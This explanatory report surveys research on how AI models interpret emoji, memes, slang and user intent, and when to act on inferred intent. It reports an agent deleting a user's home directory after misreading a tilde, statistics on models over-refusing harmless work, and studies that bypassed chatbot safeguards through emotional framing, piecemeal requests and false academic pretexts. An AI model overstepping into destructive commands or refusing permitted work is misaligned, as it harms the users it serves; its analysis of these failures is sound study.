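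Zheng and colleagues compared two different measures when they concluded that GPT-4o sees more irony in emoji than people do. They asked the model how likely it would be to choose an emoji if it wanted to be ironic. For people, they averaged how ironic the posts containing that emoji were. The kiss emoji, for example, appeared in 27 posts, nearly all of them sincere, and scored 1.22.

A smirk might be the obvious choice for someone being ironic, even if most people who post one are not being ironic. A perfect reader of emoji could therefore give it a high rating on the first question and a low one on the second. The study also used Chinese posts, while GPT-4o was trained mainly on English and is now an old model. The results are weak evidence of how well any current model detects irony.

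An even older study, *Emojis Decoded* (2024), found that ChatGPT judged the tweet "work should be fun today" to be ironic when a sad face followed it, but not without the emoji. Both answers are sensible. This was one of only three examples, so it shows that the model could use an emoji as a clue but not how often it did.

Most sarcasm tests only require a model to label the text, as *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) points out. If an employee writes "great job, everyone" after a failed launch, a model can correctly label it sarcastic without knowing whether the employee is blaming the team, the boss or himself. A manager deciding whether to discipline the employee would need to know that too.

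### Memes

*MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 models to explain 1,253 memes in their own words. About half of the memes come from anime, comics and games. An explanation had to describe the picture and its text, name the characters or works the meme refers to, supply the background knowledge, and explain the joke. The researchers broke these four parts into about 12 points per meme, and a model succeeded on a meme only if it covered every point.

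One of the Chinese memes shows Zhuge Liang, a strategist from ancient China, holding an Oscar after his rival's funeral. The joke is that his grief was a great performance. One model correctly described an ancient official with an Oscar statuette, but did not identify him or the funeral story and explained the picture as being about political scheming. It passed the description part but failed the other three, so it scored zero. After a web search, it passed all four.

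The table shows the five highest-scoring models. People's scores come from a representative sample of 150 of the memes.

| | Complete explanation (%) | Picture described (%) | Background known (%) | Complete, English memes (%) | Complete, Chinese memes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.0 | 97.0 | 90.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 | 92.3 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 49.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.7 | 86.0 | 65.5 | 72.6 | 41.8 |
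| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 72.5 | 55.1 | 53.4 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 74.7 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 28.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37.9 | 71.1 | 54.5 | 46.6 | 32.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as good as people at describing a meme, but about 20 points behind them on background knowledge. Every model had the same weakness. In moderation, an accurate description can make a wrong interpretation sound convincing. For example, a model that describes Pepe the Frog perfectly may still misinterpret his meaning on a white supremacist forum.

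The main score counts an answer as correct only if all four parts pass, so a model that calls Thanos, the villain of the *Avengers* films, "a purple titan" fails even if it understands the joke. Allowing one part to fail raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 60.3% to 73.5%. The same strict rule applied to the people in the sample, so strictness does not explain why they did better. Models released since the test may have narrowed the gap.

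Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first, also turned the human-written explanations into checklists and was one of two models that marked the answers. Both roles could have helped it. Its own marking probably isn't why it came first, because it also ranked first on the marks of the other model, GPT-5.1, alone. But GPT-5.1 used the same checklists, so they could still have given Gemini an advantage.

Wang and colleagues also gave some models web search. Ordinary search raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 40.9% to 44.1%. A tool that first looked up likely characters in a database of about 5,000 cultural references raised it to 47.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained almost nothing from ordinary search and 3.6 points from the database tool. Search helps only if the model has a good idea of what to search for. For example, a model that doesn't recognise Zhuge Liang may search for "man with Oscar".

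With ordinary search, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 17.6% of its failed explanations but turned 17.7% of its successful ones into failures. The researchers suspect that search results drew attention away from the picture. But when they told the model to reason step by step without search, it still turned 16.8% of its successes into failures, so much of the apparent damage from search may be ordinary variation between attempts. If so, a single answer is weaker evidence of what a meme means than its confident tone suggests.

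The test leaves out explicitly hateful memes, so it does not measure how well models recognise harmful intent. In older tests such as Hateful Memes (2020), models only have to label each meme. *Beyond the Literal* (2026) uses several tests that come closer to measuring this. In one, MemeReaCon, a model receives a meme with the Reddit post it appeared in and has to identify what the poster was trying to do. In others, it has to judge whether a post is sarcastic, or whether a meme is abusive in its context.

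The Reddit format is the most useful of these for judging intent, because the same picture can be an attack in one post and a complaint about such attacks in another. Even a model that told the two apart perfectly would have only the post as evidence. Douglass Mackey's vote-by-text meme was easy to understand, but his appeal depended on whether he had joined a plan made in a private group.

### What the scores leave out

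Many tests treat the majority's answer as the right one. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three people 80% of the time on whether a tweet was positive or negative about the market. Pairs of those people agreed 67% to 71% of the time. These figures don't show that GPT-5 did better than a person, because GPT-5 was compared with the majority and the people were compared with each other. If the figures are simple percentages, each person would match the majority about 85% of the time, partly because their own vote counts towards it.

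GPT-5 was therefore roughly as good as one of the human readers, a strong result across English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish. But the score does not show whose readings GPT-5 missed. The human readers also had to choose between positive and negative, so a tweet with mixed feelings had no correct label.

Scoring a model only on exact matches can make it look worse than it is. In *EmoStance* (2026), three people and four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose a fitting emoji from a list of 136. The models often disagreed with the people, but the people also often disagreed with each other. Two emoji can also express much the same attitude, such as a hug and a heart in reply to bad news.

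Agreement between models is weak evidence that they have read a message correctly. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), five models and three people assigned categories to messages. The models' choices overlapped with each other about as much as the people's did, but overlapped less with the people's choices. Models may make similar choices because they were trained on similar data. If a platform asks three chatbots about a meme and they all give the same answer, that is weaker confirmation than the same answer from three independent readers. It therefore matters that Huang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both compared their model markers with human ones.

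A model may also have seen the test items in training. Zhao and colleagues took many of their expressions from public websites that explain Chinese slang, which may be in the models' training data. Reading definitions is a legitimate way to learn slang, but the score then measures how well a model knows expressions that someone has already explained, and may overstate how well it understands new ones. Wang and colleagues are publishing their explanations along with the memes, so a future model could score well by memorizing them.

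Test items rarely include the history between two people, although courts rely on it heavily. *Does Machine "know" interpersonal pragmatics?* (2026) found that an Arabic language model could learn to recognise emoji that show respect, solidarity or encouragement. The paper lists conversation history and the relationship between the speakers among the things missing from its data. A chatbot also lacks this context when a user pastes in a single text and asks whether it is a threat, unless the user mentions, for example, that they fought with the sender that morning.

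An average score can also hide very uneven errors. Claude Opus 5 completely explained 70.6% of the memes about public life but only 23.4% of those about anime, comics and games. GPT-5.1 defined 74% of the English abbreviations that Chinese internet users have adopted, but only 47% of the abbreviations formed from Chinese words. The English and Chinese memes came from different websites and covered different topics, so language alone doesn't explain the gap in scores between them. But when Wang and colleagues compared only memes about anime, comics and games, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher in English (65%) than in Chinese (47%).

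Differences between dialects of one language are harder to measure. Mehta and Giunchiglia report that false positives were 23% higher for expressions common among young people from minorities, but do not explain how they measured this. A school that wanted to monitor messages with a model would learn more from testing it on its own students' conversations, with the students' explanations of what they meant, than from any of these averages.

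## From what the words mean to what the user wants

A model that explains a slang term correctly may still not know what its user wants. Suppose someone tells a chatbot "she blocked me", adds a skull emoji, and asks how to find "her new insta fr". To respond well, the model has to decode the message, identify the task and judge the user's purpose. To decode the message, it has to recognise that the skull expresses embarrassed laughter, "insta" is Instagram and "fr" means "for real". The task is to find a woman's new account. The user's purpose might be to return her laptop or to keep harassing her.

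If the sender is harassing her, a model that explains how to find the account has interpreted every symbol and identified the task correctly, but misjudged the purpose. Better knowledge of slang would not have helped, because the best clue was the plain phrase "she blocked me".

Purpose also matters when nobody could get hurt. When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, some chatbots recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Chris Hay, an engineer quoted by IBM, said the models that failed were typically smaller or had their "thinking" mode switched off. A model could work out the purpose of that trip from the question and some common sense, but it can't do that with the Instagram message, which fits both purposes.

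Tests of "intent" often cover only part of this. EMODIS, the test of emoji in two contexts, measured decoding. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) mostly tested whether models could identify a task or an immediate aim. It turned 49 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions about what a speaker or writer wants, such as to book a flight or cite a paper for its data. None of the 20 models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored above 60 out of 100. Yin and colleagues estimated human performance at about 81, based on the original datasets rather than on people taking the new test.

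Training a model on similar questions raised its score by more than 30 points, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliarity with how the datasets label intentions. However, the gains also carried over to subjects left out of the training. Most models did worse than random guessing on a harder set of 470 questions, but Yin and colleagues had picked those questions because every open-source model had got them wrong. Questions picked this way are also more likely to have a doubtful answer key.

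### A tilde that means "home"

Emoticons can cause a failure at the decoding step because programmers use the same punctuation marks in commands. *False Friends in the Shell* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an agent, a model that can run commands on a computer. A user asks it to do some testing, which includes creating a folder called "tmp". Pleased with the result, the user then tells it to delete the folder and ends the message with a tilde (~), which many people type to sound relaxed.

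On Unix-like systems, a tilde is also shorthand for the user's home directory, where people keep their documents and settings. The user's purpose was obvious, since people often clear up after a test. But the agent, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, misread the tilde and issued a command to delete the whole home directory.

To find out how common such mistakes are, Jiang and colleagues started with about 62,000 emoticons from online forums and kept 20,522 that contain symbols used in code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote conversations about 21 kinds of coding task, such as deleting files or changing a database, with a slot for an emoticon at the end of the user's last message. The researchers filled the slots, favouring emoticons that look most like code. This produced 3,757 test cases, and six models answered each one five times.

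On average, 38.6% of the answers did not do what the user had asked. The rate ranged from 34.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 43.8% for GLM-4.6. More than 90% of these wrong answers were valid code, so a syntax check would not have caught them. Another model judged that 52% of the wrong but valid answers would do something risky that the user had not asked for, such as deleting extra files. Most of the rest did not finish the task.

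These figures do not measure how often an emoticon would mislead a coding assistant in everyday use. The researchers encouraged Claude to leave out the object of the last instruction, so a message might read "Now remove" followed by an emoticon. The emoticon then appears where a file name would normally go, and a human programmer might hesitate too. The researchers also counted every answer that worked differently from the reference answer as confusion, so the rate may include ordinary coding mistakes. Running the same requests without emoticons would show how many.

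Some of the dangers also look smaller on inspection. In one test, a user asked GLM-4.6 to remove a folder called ".cache_temp" and added the emoticon \*-). The model wrote a command that would also delete anything whose name ends in a hyphen. The paper lists a database backup and a system log among the files at risk, but neither name ends in a hyphen, so the command would not have deleted them.

The models were mostly small or cheap ones from 2025, and newer versions have replaced several of them. Emoticons are also not very common in messages to coding assistants. In a survey of 60 developers, 14 said they had used them, and only two did so at least once a day. Losing a home directory this way is rare, but it is still serious for the person it happens to.

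Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce the confusion on 210 of the test cases by changing the models' instructions. They asked the models to think step by step, asked them to separate their reasoning from their actions, or warned them that the user often types emoticons and that these are not code.

| Confused answers (%) | No help | Step by step | Reasoning kept separate | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
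| GPT-4.1-mini | 39.2 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.1 | 38.4 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5 | 40.5 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 41.8 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 40.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 49.0 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 52.6 |

The warning lowered the average by less than half a percentage point and made two models worse. These results are surprising because the warning described the exact mistake to avoid. One possible reason is that the experiment's standing instructions also required minimal answers without explanations, which may have discouraged the models from working through the problem or asking about it.

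Agent software did not solve the problem either. The researchers gave 105 requests that had already confused GPT-4.1-mini to two agents built on that model, and the agents still got 76% and 68% of them wrong.

### Requests that sound worse than they are

Programmers say they "kill" a process when they stop a running program. A model that reacts to the word alone may refuse to explain how to do it, which is an example of over-refusal. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) became the standard test for over-refusal. It has 250 safe requests, many with alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, so a model can't do well by answering everything. One successor, *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), has 340 safe requests and 240 unsafe ones, plus a separate set of longer conversations.

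The text usually makes the intent clear in these cases, because hardly anyone who asks how to kill a Python process is thinking of violence. But a model's refusal rate doesn't show how well it tells safe requests from unsafe ones, because making a model more cautious may lead it to refuse more of both.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured the two effects separately. They gave 13 models the same requests under 72 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model. They then took the share of unsafe requests each model refused (H) and the share of safe requests it refused (F), and converted both to z-scores, which give a percentage's position on a bell curve:

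- **Ability to tell requests apart:** d′ = z(H) − z(F). A higher number is better.
- **Reluctance to refuse:** c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. A lower number means that the model refuses more readily.

When the system prompts became more detailed and added a rule for doubtful cases, the average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ hardly changed (2.36 and 2.41). For a model with those averages, refusals would rise from about 75% to about 80% of unsafe requests, and from 4.6% to 5.8% of safe ones. The other unsafe requests did not all get harmful answers, since clarifying questions and safe partial help also counted as not refusing.

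The choice of model affected d′ much more, with scores ranging from 0.98 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.88. The top three models each answered only 28 to 30 requests, so a single mistake could change their order.

Developers' own results also show that the two errors can change independently. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Those results come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 5 fixed Sonnet 5's over-refusal in cybersecurity.

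Some over-refusal comes from safeguards that react to a request's topic and ignore the user's purpose. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed them to an older model.

Language models can give much more useful information when the user states a harmless purpose. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, collected 398 requests that sound harmful and gave each a harmless purpose. In one, a person taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. For each request, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of harmless information that would serve the purpose. The 14 models tested supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the list when they saw only the request, and between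 25.1% and 72.1% when they also saw the purpose.

GPT-5.4, for example, went from 31% to 63%, while its harm score rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues conclude that models withhold information because they misinterpret intent. That is probably part of the reason, but stating the purpose also changes the task. Nobody could guess from a bare question about impersonation that the sender wants to know how celebrities develop a brand voice. The researchers also knew that every stated purpose was true, whereas a chatbot has to take the user's word for it.

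### Requests that sound better than they are

The opposite error is to treat a harmful request as harmless because it uses neutral words. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), four models answered multiple-choice questions about whether a user wanted to cause harm, learn general facts, or learn how to defend against harm. They recognised openly harmful requests nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers reworded the same requests to sound neutral, the models chose "general facts" nearly 100% of the time.

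That is an error rate of almost 100% by the test's answer key, which is written as if the sender still has the original aim. Suppose someone rewrites "how do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?" as "how do burglars get into houses without a key?" Novelists and worried homeowners also ask the second question, and they probably outnumber burglars. So "general facts" would be the best guess about a typical sender, even though it is wrong about this one.

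Hussain, Salahuddin and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Beyond Context*, got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models by adding emotional framing, revealing a request bit by bit, or claiming an academic purpose. They attribute this to models' inability to understand context and recognise intent. Deception explains the academic cases at least as well, because a model can understand a false excuse and still have no way to check it. Turning on the models' reasoning made the problem worse, although reasoning seems to help with the car wash example. Longer reasoning may only produce a fuller answer if that reasoning doesn't address why the user is asking.

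A harmless answer is also weak evidence that a model understood the purpose. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, point out that a model may give one because it recognised a disguised harmful task and refused, or because it never worked out what the task was. In their tests, rates of harmful output could be similar even when rates of recognising the task were very different. When requests were disguised as formal logic, models often recognised the task and helped anyway.

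A model that is bad at slang can look safer than it is. If it doesn't recognize "tickets" as slang for cocaine, it can't give a dealer useful advice about selling it. A new version that recognizes the slang might give more harmful answers unless its judgment improves too.

### Noticing ambiguity and asking about it

A model that is unsure what a user wants could ask. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that users often leave out necessary details, while most tests give models complete instructions. Several newer studies deliberately leave something out of the instructions. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents this way, counts only an explicit request to the user as asking for clarification. Uncertainty in the model's private reasoning does not count, because the user can't respond to it.

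In *False Friends in the Shell*, only 486 of the models' 112,710 answers (0.4%) contained a request for clarification about emoticons, and 389 of those came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Jiang and colleagues largely attribute the lower confusion rates of Claude and Qwen3-Coder to such questions. But questions made up only about 2% of Claude's answers and at most 0.5% of Qwen's, so they can explain only part of Claude's lower rate and almost none of Qwen's. The researchers looked for questions only in answers without valid code, so they may have missed some.

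*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested how agents respond to vague instructions for running computer systems. Its 69 groups of tasks, based on real incidents, varied how clear the instruction was, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do, while the safe action stayed the same. Across five set-ups of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Signs that a mistake would do widespread damage had little effect. A careful engineer told to "delete the old database", by contrast, would be more likely to ask which one if customers were still using one of them.

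Developers can get models to ask for clarification more often by encouraging it in the system prompt. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, 47.4% of answers asked for clarification under prompts that encouraged it, compared with 32.3% under the other prompts. These rates are rough because a small model labelled the answers without seeing the requests. A human checker agreed with the final labels on only 69% of a sample of 105 answers from the three leading models.

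An agent can ask more often without being better at knowing when to ask. If half of 100 instructions are vague, an agent that always asks will catch all 50 but also ask 50 unnecessary questions. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore reports two figures for an agent trained to ask useful questions. The agent asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions, and across both vague and clear instructions it was right about whether to ask 84% of the time. Other methods asked roughly as often but were considerably worse at telling when a question was needed.

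These results are only indirect evidence of calibration. If a model is well calibrated, the guesses it makes with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *CLEAT*'s figures show whether the agent made the right choice, but not whether it was more confident when it was right. Researchers could test calibration about tasks fairly easily, since they know what detail they removed. To test calibration about purposes, they would need to know what each sender planned, and senders with harmful plans have good reason to lie.

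Some evidence suggests that language models are overconfident about users. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Leqi (2026) found that models with an explicit schema for information about the user asked for missing details. Without the schema, they tended to guess confidently.

Asking questions also has drawbacks. Hay said that a model asking why someone is going to the car wash "would get annoying really quickly". *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, a test that penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should. It also notes that asking recovers only part of the performance that agents lose to vague instructions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, stresses that a question helps only if the user can answer it. Someone who reports that an app crashed can usually say which button they pressed, but not which line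 of code failed.

Clarifying questions are better at finding out what a user wants done than why. The user who typed the tilde wants the agent to know which folder to delete and will readily answer. Someone looking for a woman who has blocked him may not want the chatbot to know why. In *Useless but Safe?*, GPT-5.4 supplied 65% of the useful information over a conversation in which the user explained a harmless purpose, but only 43% when the user just objected or rephrased the request. Explaining a purpose helps honest users, but a dishonest user can give the same explanation.

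### The same message from different people

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that safety classifiers, which label requests as harmful or safe, improved when their training included descriptions of the user's intent. That makes sense for a request about killing a process, where describing the goal removes the apparent danger. The result is some evidence that models that get better at reading cues also get better at recognizing what people intend. But the study judged the descriptions against the text of the request, so it does not show that the classifiers could predict what the senders went on to do.

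The strongest objection is that people with different purposes can send the same message. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or someone planning to break into one. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses a question about which features of viral proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect.

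Under the formal definition in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), a model understands intent if it responds the same way to different wordings of one intent and differently to requests with different intents. If a defender and an attacker type the same words and the model has no other information about them, it has to treat them alike, so it can't meet the second condition however well it interprets the words.

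Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for vulnerabilities, and 10 of them plan an attack. From the text alone, a model can do no better than give each sender a 1% chance of being an attacker. Interpreting the text better might improve the calibration of a model that had put the chance at 30%, but it still would not identify the 10 attackers.

The objection is weaker when people with different purposes write differently. The person who wants to return a laptop might mention it, and the harasser might include an insult or ask for the woman's address as well. A model can use these details to tell some senders apart. Longer conversations usually contain more of them.

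But many of these clues are easy to fake once people know they matter. The harasser can leave out "she blocked me" and invent the laptop. Wybitul notes that adversaries can easily fabricate context in a chat and can split a harmful project into a series of ordinary-looking questions. Better reading therefore helps a model most with people who aren't trying to hide anything.

A court faces the same difficulty if it has only the message, but prosecutors can often find other evidence, as they did in James Burger's internet searches. A chatbot usually has only the conversation. For its most capable cybersecurity models, OpenAI checks who some users are, which gives it evidence that a user can't simply type into the chat. But a security engineer who passes the check could still be planning to attack a former employer.

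## When to act on inferred intent

People and AI systems often have to decide what to do without being sure what someone intends. A chatbot has to reply, a coding agent has to run a command or hold back, and a school official who receives an alert has to choose between phoning a parent and phoning the police. They all act on inferred intent, which is a conclusion about what someone wants or plans but has not stated.

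### The argument for acting

The argument for acting on an inferred intent straight away has four premises:

1. The reader understood the cue correctly.
2. The cue shows what this particular person intends.
3. The reader's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the reader is right.
4. Waiting would cost more than acting on a mistake.

The officer who opened a screenshot of "gym tomorrow, nobody survives", with fire and skull emoji, would need all four to justify arresting the boy that night.

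He may have misunderstood the cue, because he had never heard of the basketball tournament. Models that know more slang will make fewer mistakes like this, but they will still miss jokes that depend on something only the boy's classmates know.

The officer may know what people usually mean by such a post and still be wrong about what this boy means, because someone boasting and someone planning an attack could both have written it.

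Calibration is hard to check because the officer, unlike a weather forecaster, may never learn whether he was right. If he visits the boy and nothing happens the next day, the boy may have planned nothing, or the visit may have stopped him.

The comparison between waiting and acting leaves out less drastic options, such as the officer phoning the school first. This objection is weaker if the post says "in ten minutes", because there may be no time to ask anyone.

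The argument also assumes that the action would help. Deleting the boy's account, for example, would not keep him away from the gym.

### A million messages

Calibration is especially difficult when the thing a detector looks for is rare. Suppose a platform scans a million messages and 100 of them are real threats, a base rate of 0.01%. Its detector catches 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages:

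- Real threats flagged: 95% of 100 = 95
- Harmless messages flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.94%

A student flagged by the detector has a less than 1% chance of being dangerous, though a principal who hears that it catches 95% of threats may think the chance is 95%. Catching every threat would hardly change the real chance, but cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to nearly 9%.

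The flag is still useful. A flagged message is about 94 times as likely to be a real threat as one picked at random, and flagging reduces a million messages to about 10,000 that people could read. If those people recognised 90% of the real threats and dismissed 95% of the false positives, they would be left with about 86 real threats and 500 harmless messages, so roughly one in seven would be real. But the two stages together would miss 14 threats. The improvement also depends on people and software making different mistakes, and both may mistake a violent joke for a threat.

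A low probability can justify action if the possible harm is great enough. If missing a threat were 1,000 times as bad as needlessly troubling someone, and acting always prevented the harm, acting would be worthwhile whenever a threat was more than about 0.1% likely to be real. Every flagged message in the example exceeds that threshold. Applying the rule literally would mean sending police to 9,999 harmless people to reach 95 dangerous ones. But someone can first read the conversation around each message, which takes far less effort than a police visit and would clear most of the 9,999.

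### Asking before acting

An agent that is about to delete something can easily check the user's intent by asking. Suppose a wrong deletion does the user 100 units of harm and a question that settles the matter does 1. If *p* is the chance that the agent has understood the instruction, acting without asking does (1 − *p*) × 100 units of harm on average, while asking always does 1. Acting without asking is better only if *p* is above 99%. Even at 95%, it does five times as much harm on average as asking.

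The threshold depends on the stakes. If the deleted file goes to a recycle bin and the penalty for a mistake is only 2, the agent should ask only when it is less than 50% sure. This fits the complaint that a chatbot would soon become annoying if it asked why someone was going to the car wash.

An overconfident agent will misapply this rule. If it reports 99.5% confidence in cases where it is right only 95% of the time, it will never ask in those cases, and the expected loss over 100 such deletions will be about 500, compared with 100 if it asked each time. A rule about asking could have helped the agent that mistook a friendly tilde for the home directory only if the agent had first noticed that it might be wrong.

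Asking the user does not always prevent a mistake, since the user may click "yes" without reading. But even if questions caught just half of the mistakes, the threshold for acting without asking would fall only from 99% to 98%. This calculation does not apply when the user has a reason to lie, as a man looking for a woman who blocked him might.

### Seven possible responses

The table compares what a mistake would cost under each response, and how far anyone could undo it.

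| Response | If the guess about intent is wrong | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A person with a harmful plan gets help | No, once they have read it |
| Ask | An honest user loses a few seconds | Almost completely |
| Answer in part | An honest user gets less than they need | Usually, if they can explain or look elsewhere |
| Refuse | An honest user gets nothing and may feel accused | Usually, in the same ways |
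| Restrict the account | The user loses access to a service and perhaps to their work | Yes, if someone reviews complaints promptly |
| Alert a parent, teacher or counsellor | The user loses privacy, and may be in danger if that adult is part of the problem | Only partly |
| Call the police | Officers may frighten, search or arrest a harmless person | They can release the person, but cannot take back the experience |

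Answering is the mildest response for the user, but it can be the hardest to undo for everyone else. A model can't take back working instructions for a poison, while a wrong refusal does most people little harm. It therefore makes sense to refuse a dangerous request on evidence that would be far too weak for a call to the police. But sometimes refusing isn't enough. If someone writes that he has a gun and is outside his former partner's house, refusing to chat with him doesn't protect her.

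### OpenAI's approach: judging the answer

Developers can avoid some guesses about intent by judging the safety of the answer instead. OpenAI calls its version "safe completions" and used it to train GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with guessing intent using two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The details would be equally useful to a bomber however the request was worded. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, fully answered the request that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light".

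A model trained on safe completions chooses between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During training, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two. A very helpful but clearly dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A safe refusal that offers something useful might score 1 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.5, so the model learns to give whatever help is safe.

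To test this, the researchers trained two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, compared the models' replies to requests about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. In automated grading, however, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly less serious.

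GPT-5 also made milder mistakes than o3 on questions about dangerous biology. Graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's rule-breaking answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differed in many other ways, so safe completions may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI has since released newer models.

One objection is that honest experts get less than they need. In the firework example, GPT-5 referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data but withheld the figures, which a licensed technician might have wanted. Another objection is that a person can combine several harmless answers into something dangerous. Developers would miss this if they judged each answer alone, so they also have to consider the whole conversation.

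The approach also doesn't remove intent from the decision. Under OpenAI's policy, the model refuses a user who says "I want to blow up this building", even if it could otherwise provide the information. That seems right for a sincere statement, but students say such things about exam halls without meaning them, and the model still has to tell the two apart. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a different compromise, which keeps the line between answering and refusing but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals. This makes a mistaken refusal less harmful, but the model still has to decide whom to refuse.

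### Anthropic's approach: considering everyone who might ask

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message and choosing the best reply to all of them. If they asked which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most would be curious or concerned about safety. The information is also easy to find, so Claude can say what not to mix and why. It should be more hesitant if they asked for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

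Whether to answer depends on the possible harm and benefit as well as the share of dangerous senders. Suppose an answer gives each of 999 honest users 1 unit of benefit, and one other user would use it to do 50 units of extra harm. Answering then does more good than harm, by 999 units to 50. If the extra harm were 1 million units, as it could be with a virus, refusing would be better even though 99.9% of the users were honest. Anthropic says that some tasks are too risky even if only one user in a million could cause harm, while others are acceptable even if most users have bad intentions.

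This approach suits informal signals because the model doesn't have to decide what a single skull emoji means. If someone asks how to whittle a knife and adds that his sister ate his leftovers and is "so dead" 💀, nearly everyone who would write that is joking, and whittling instructions would give little help to the rare person who isn't. In the constitution's more explicit example, the user wants to whittle a knife "so that I can kill my sister". Claude should refuse, and it may stay wary even if the user then claims to be joking. That is reasonable for a chatbot, because a user who was joking loses only a whittling lesson, but the same evidence would hardly justify an arrest.

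The main difficulty is that nobody knows who the 1,000 senders are, so a model has to estimate the mix. The estimate could easily be wrong for a group whose language appears in the training data mostly through crime reports, and teenagers who use such slang innocently would then get worse answers. Even when the estimate is accurate, an honest person can be unfairly refused because of what strangers might do. Anthropic's remedy is to refuse politely and acknowledge that the user is probably not malicious, which makes the refusal less insulting but doesn't make it more useful.

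A dishonest user can also copy the wording of honest ones. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic accepts that Claude usually can't verify what users say about themselves, and argues that someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the harm. That is a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't protect the victim. The constitution also says that Claude need not act as the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude can have their own safeguards. That is a good reason for Claude not to refuse too often, provided those safeguards work.

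Both approaches mostly concern what a model says to its user. Whether to tell someone else about the user is a separate decision, and schools already make it often.

### School monitoring

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. In August 2023 Gaggle flagged a message from a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. Her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her "Mexican". When one asked about her plans for later that week, she replied "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Police arrested her the same morning.

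According to her mother, officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl, and she spent the night in a cell (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Associated Press). A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Her mother called the comment "wrong" and "stupid" but not a threat.

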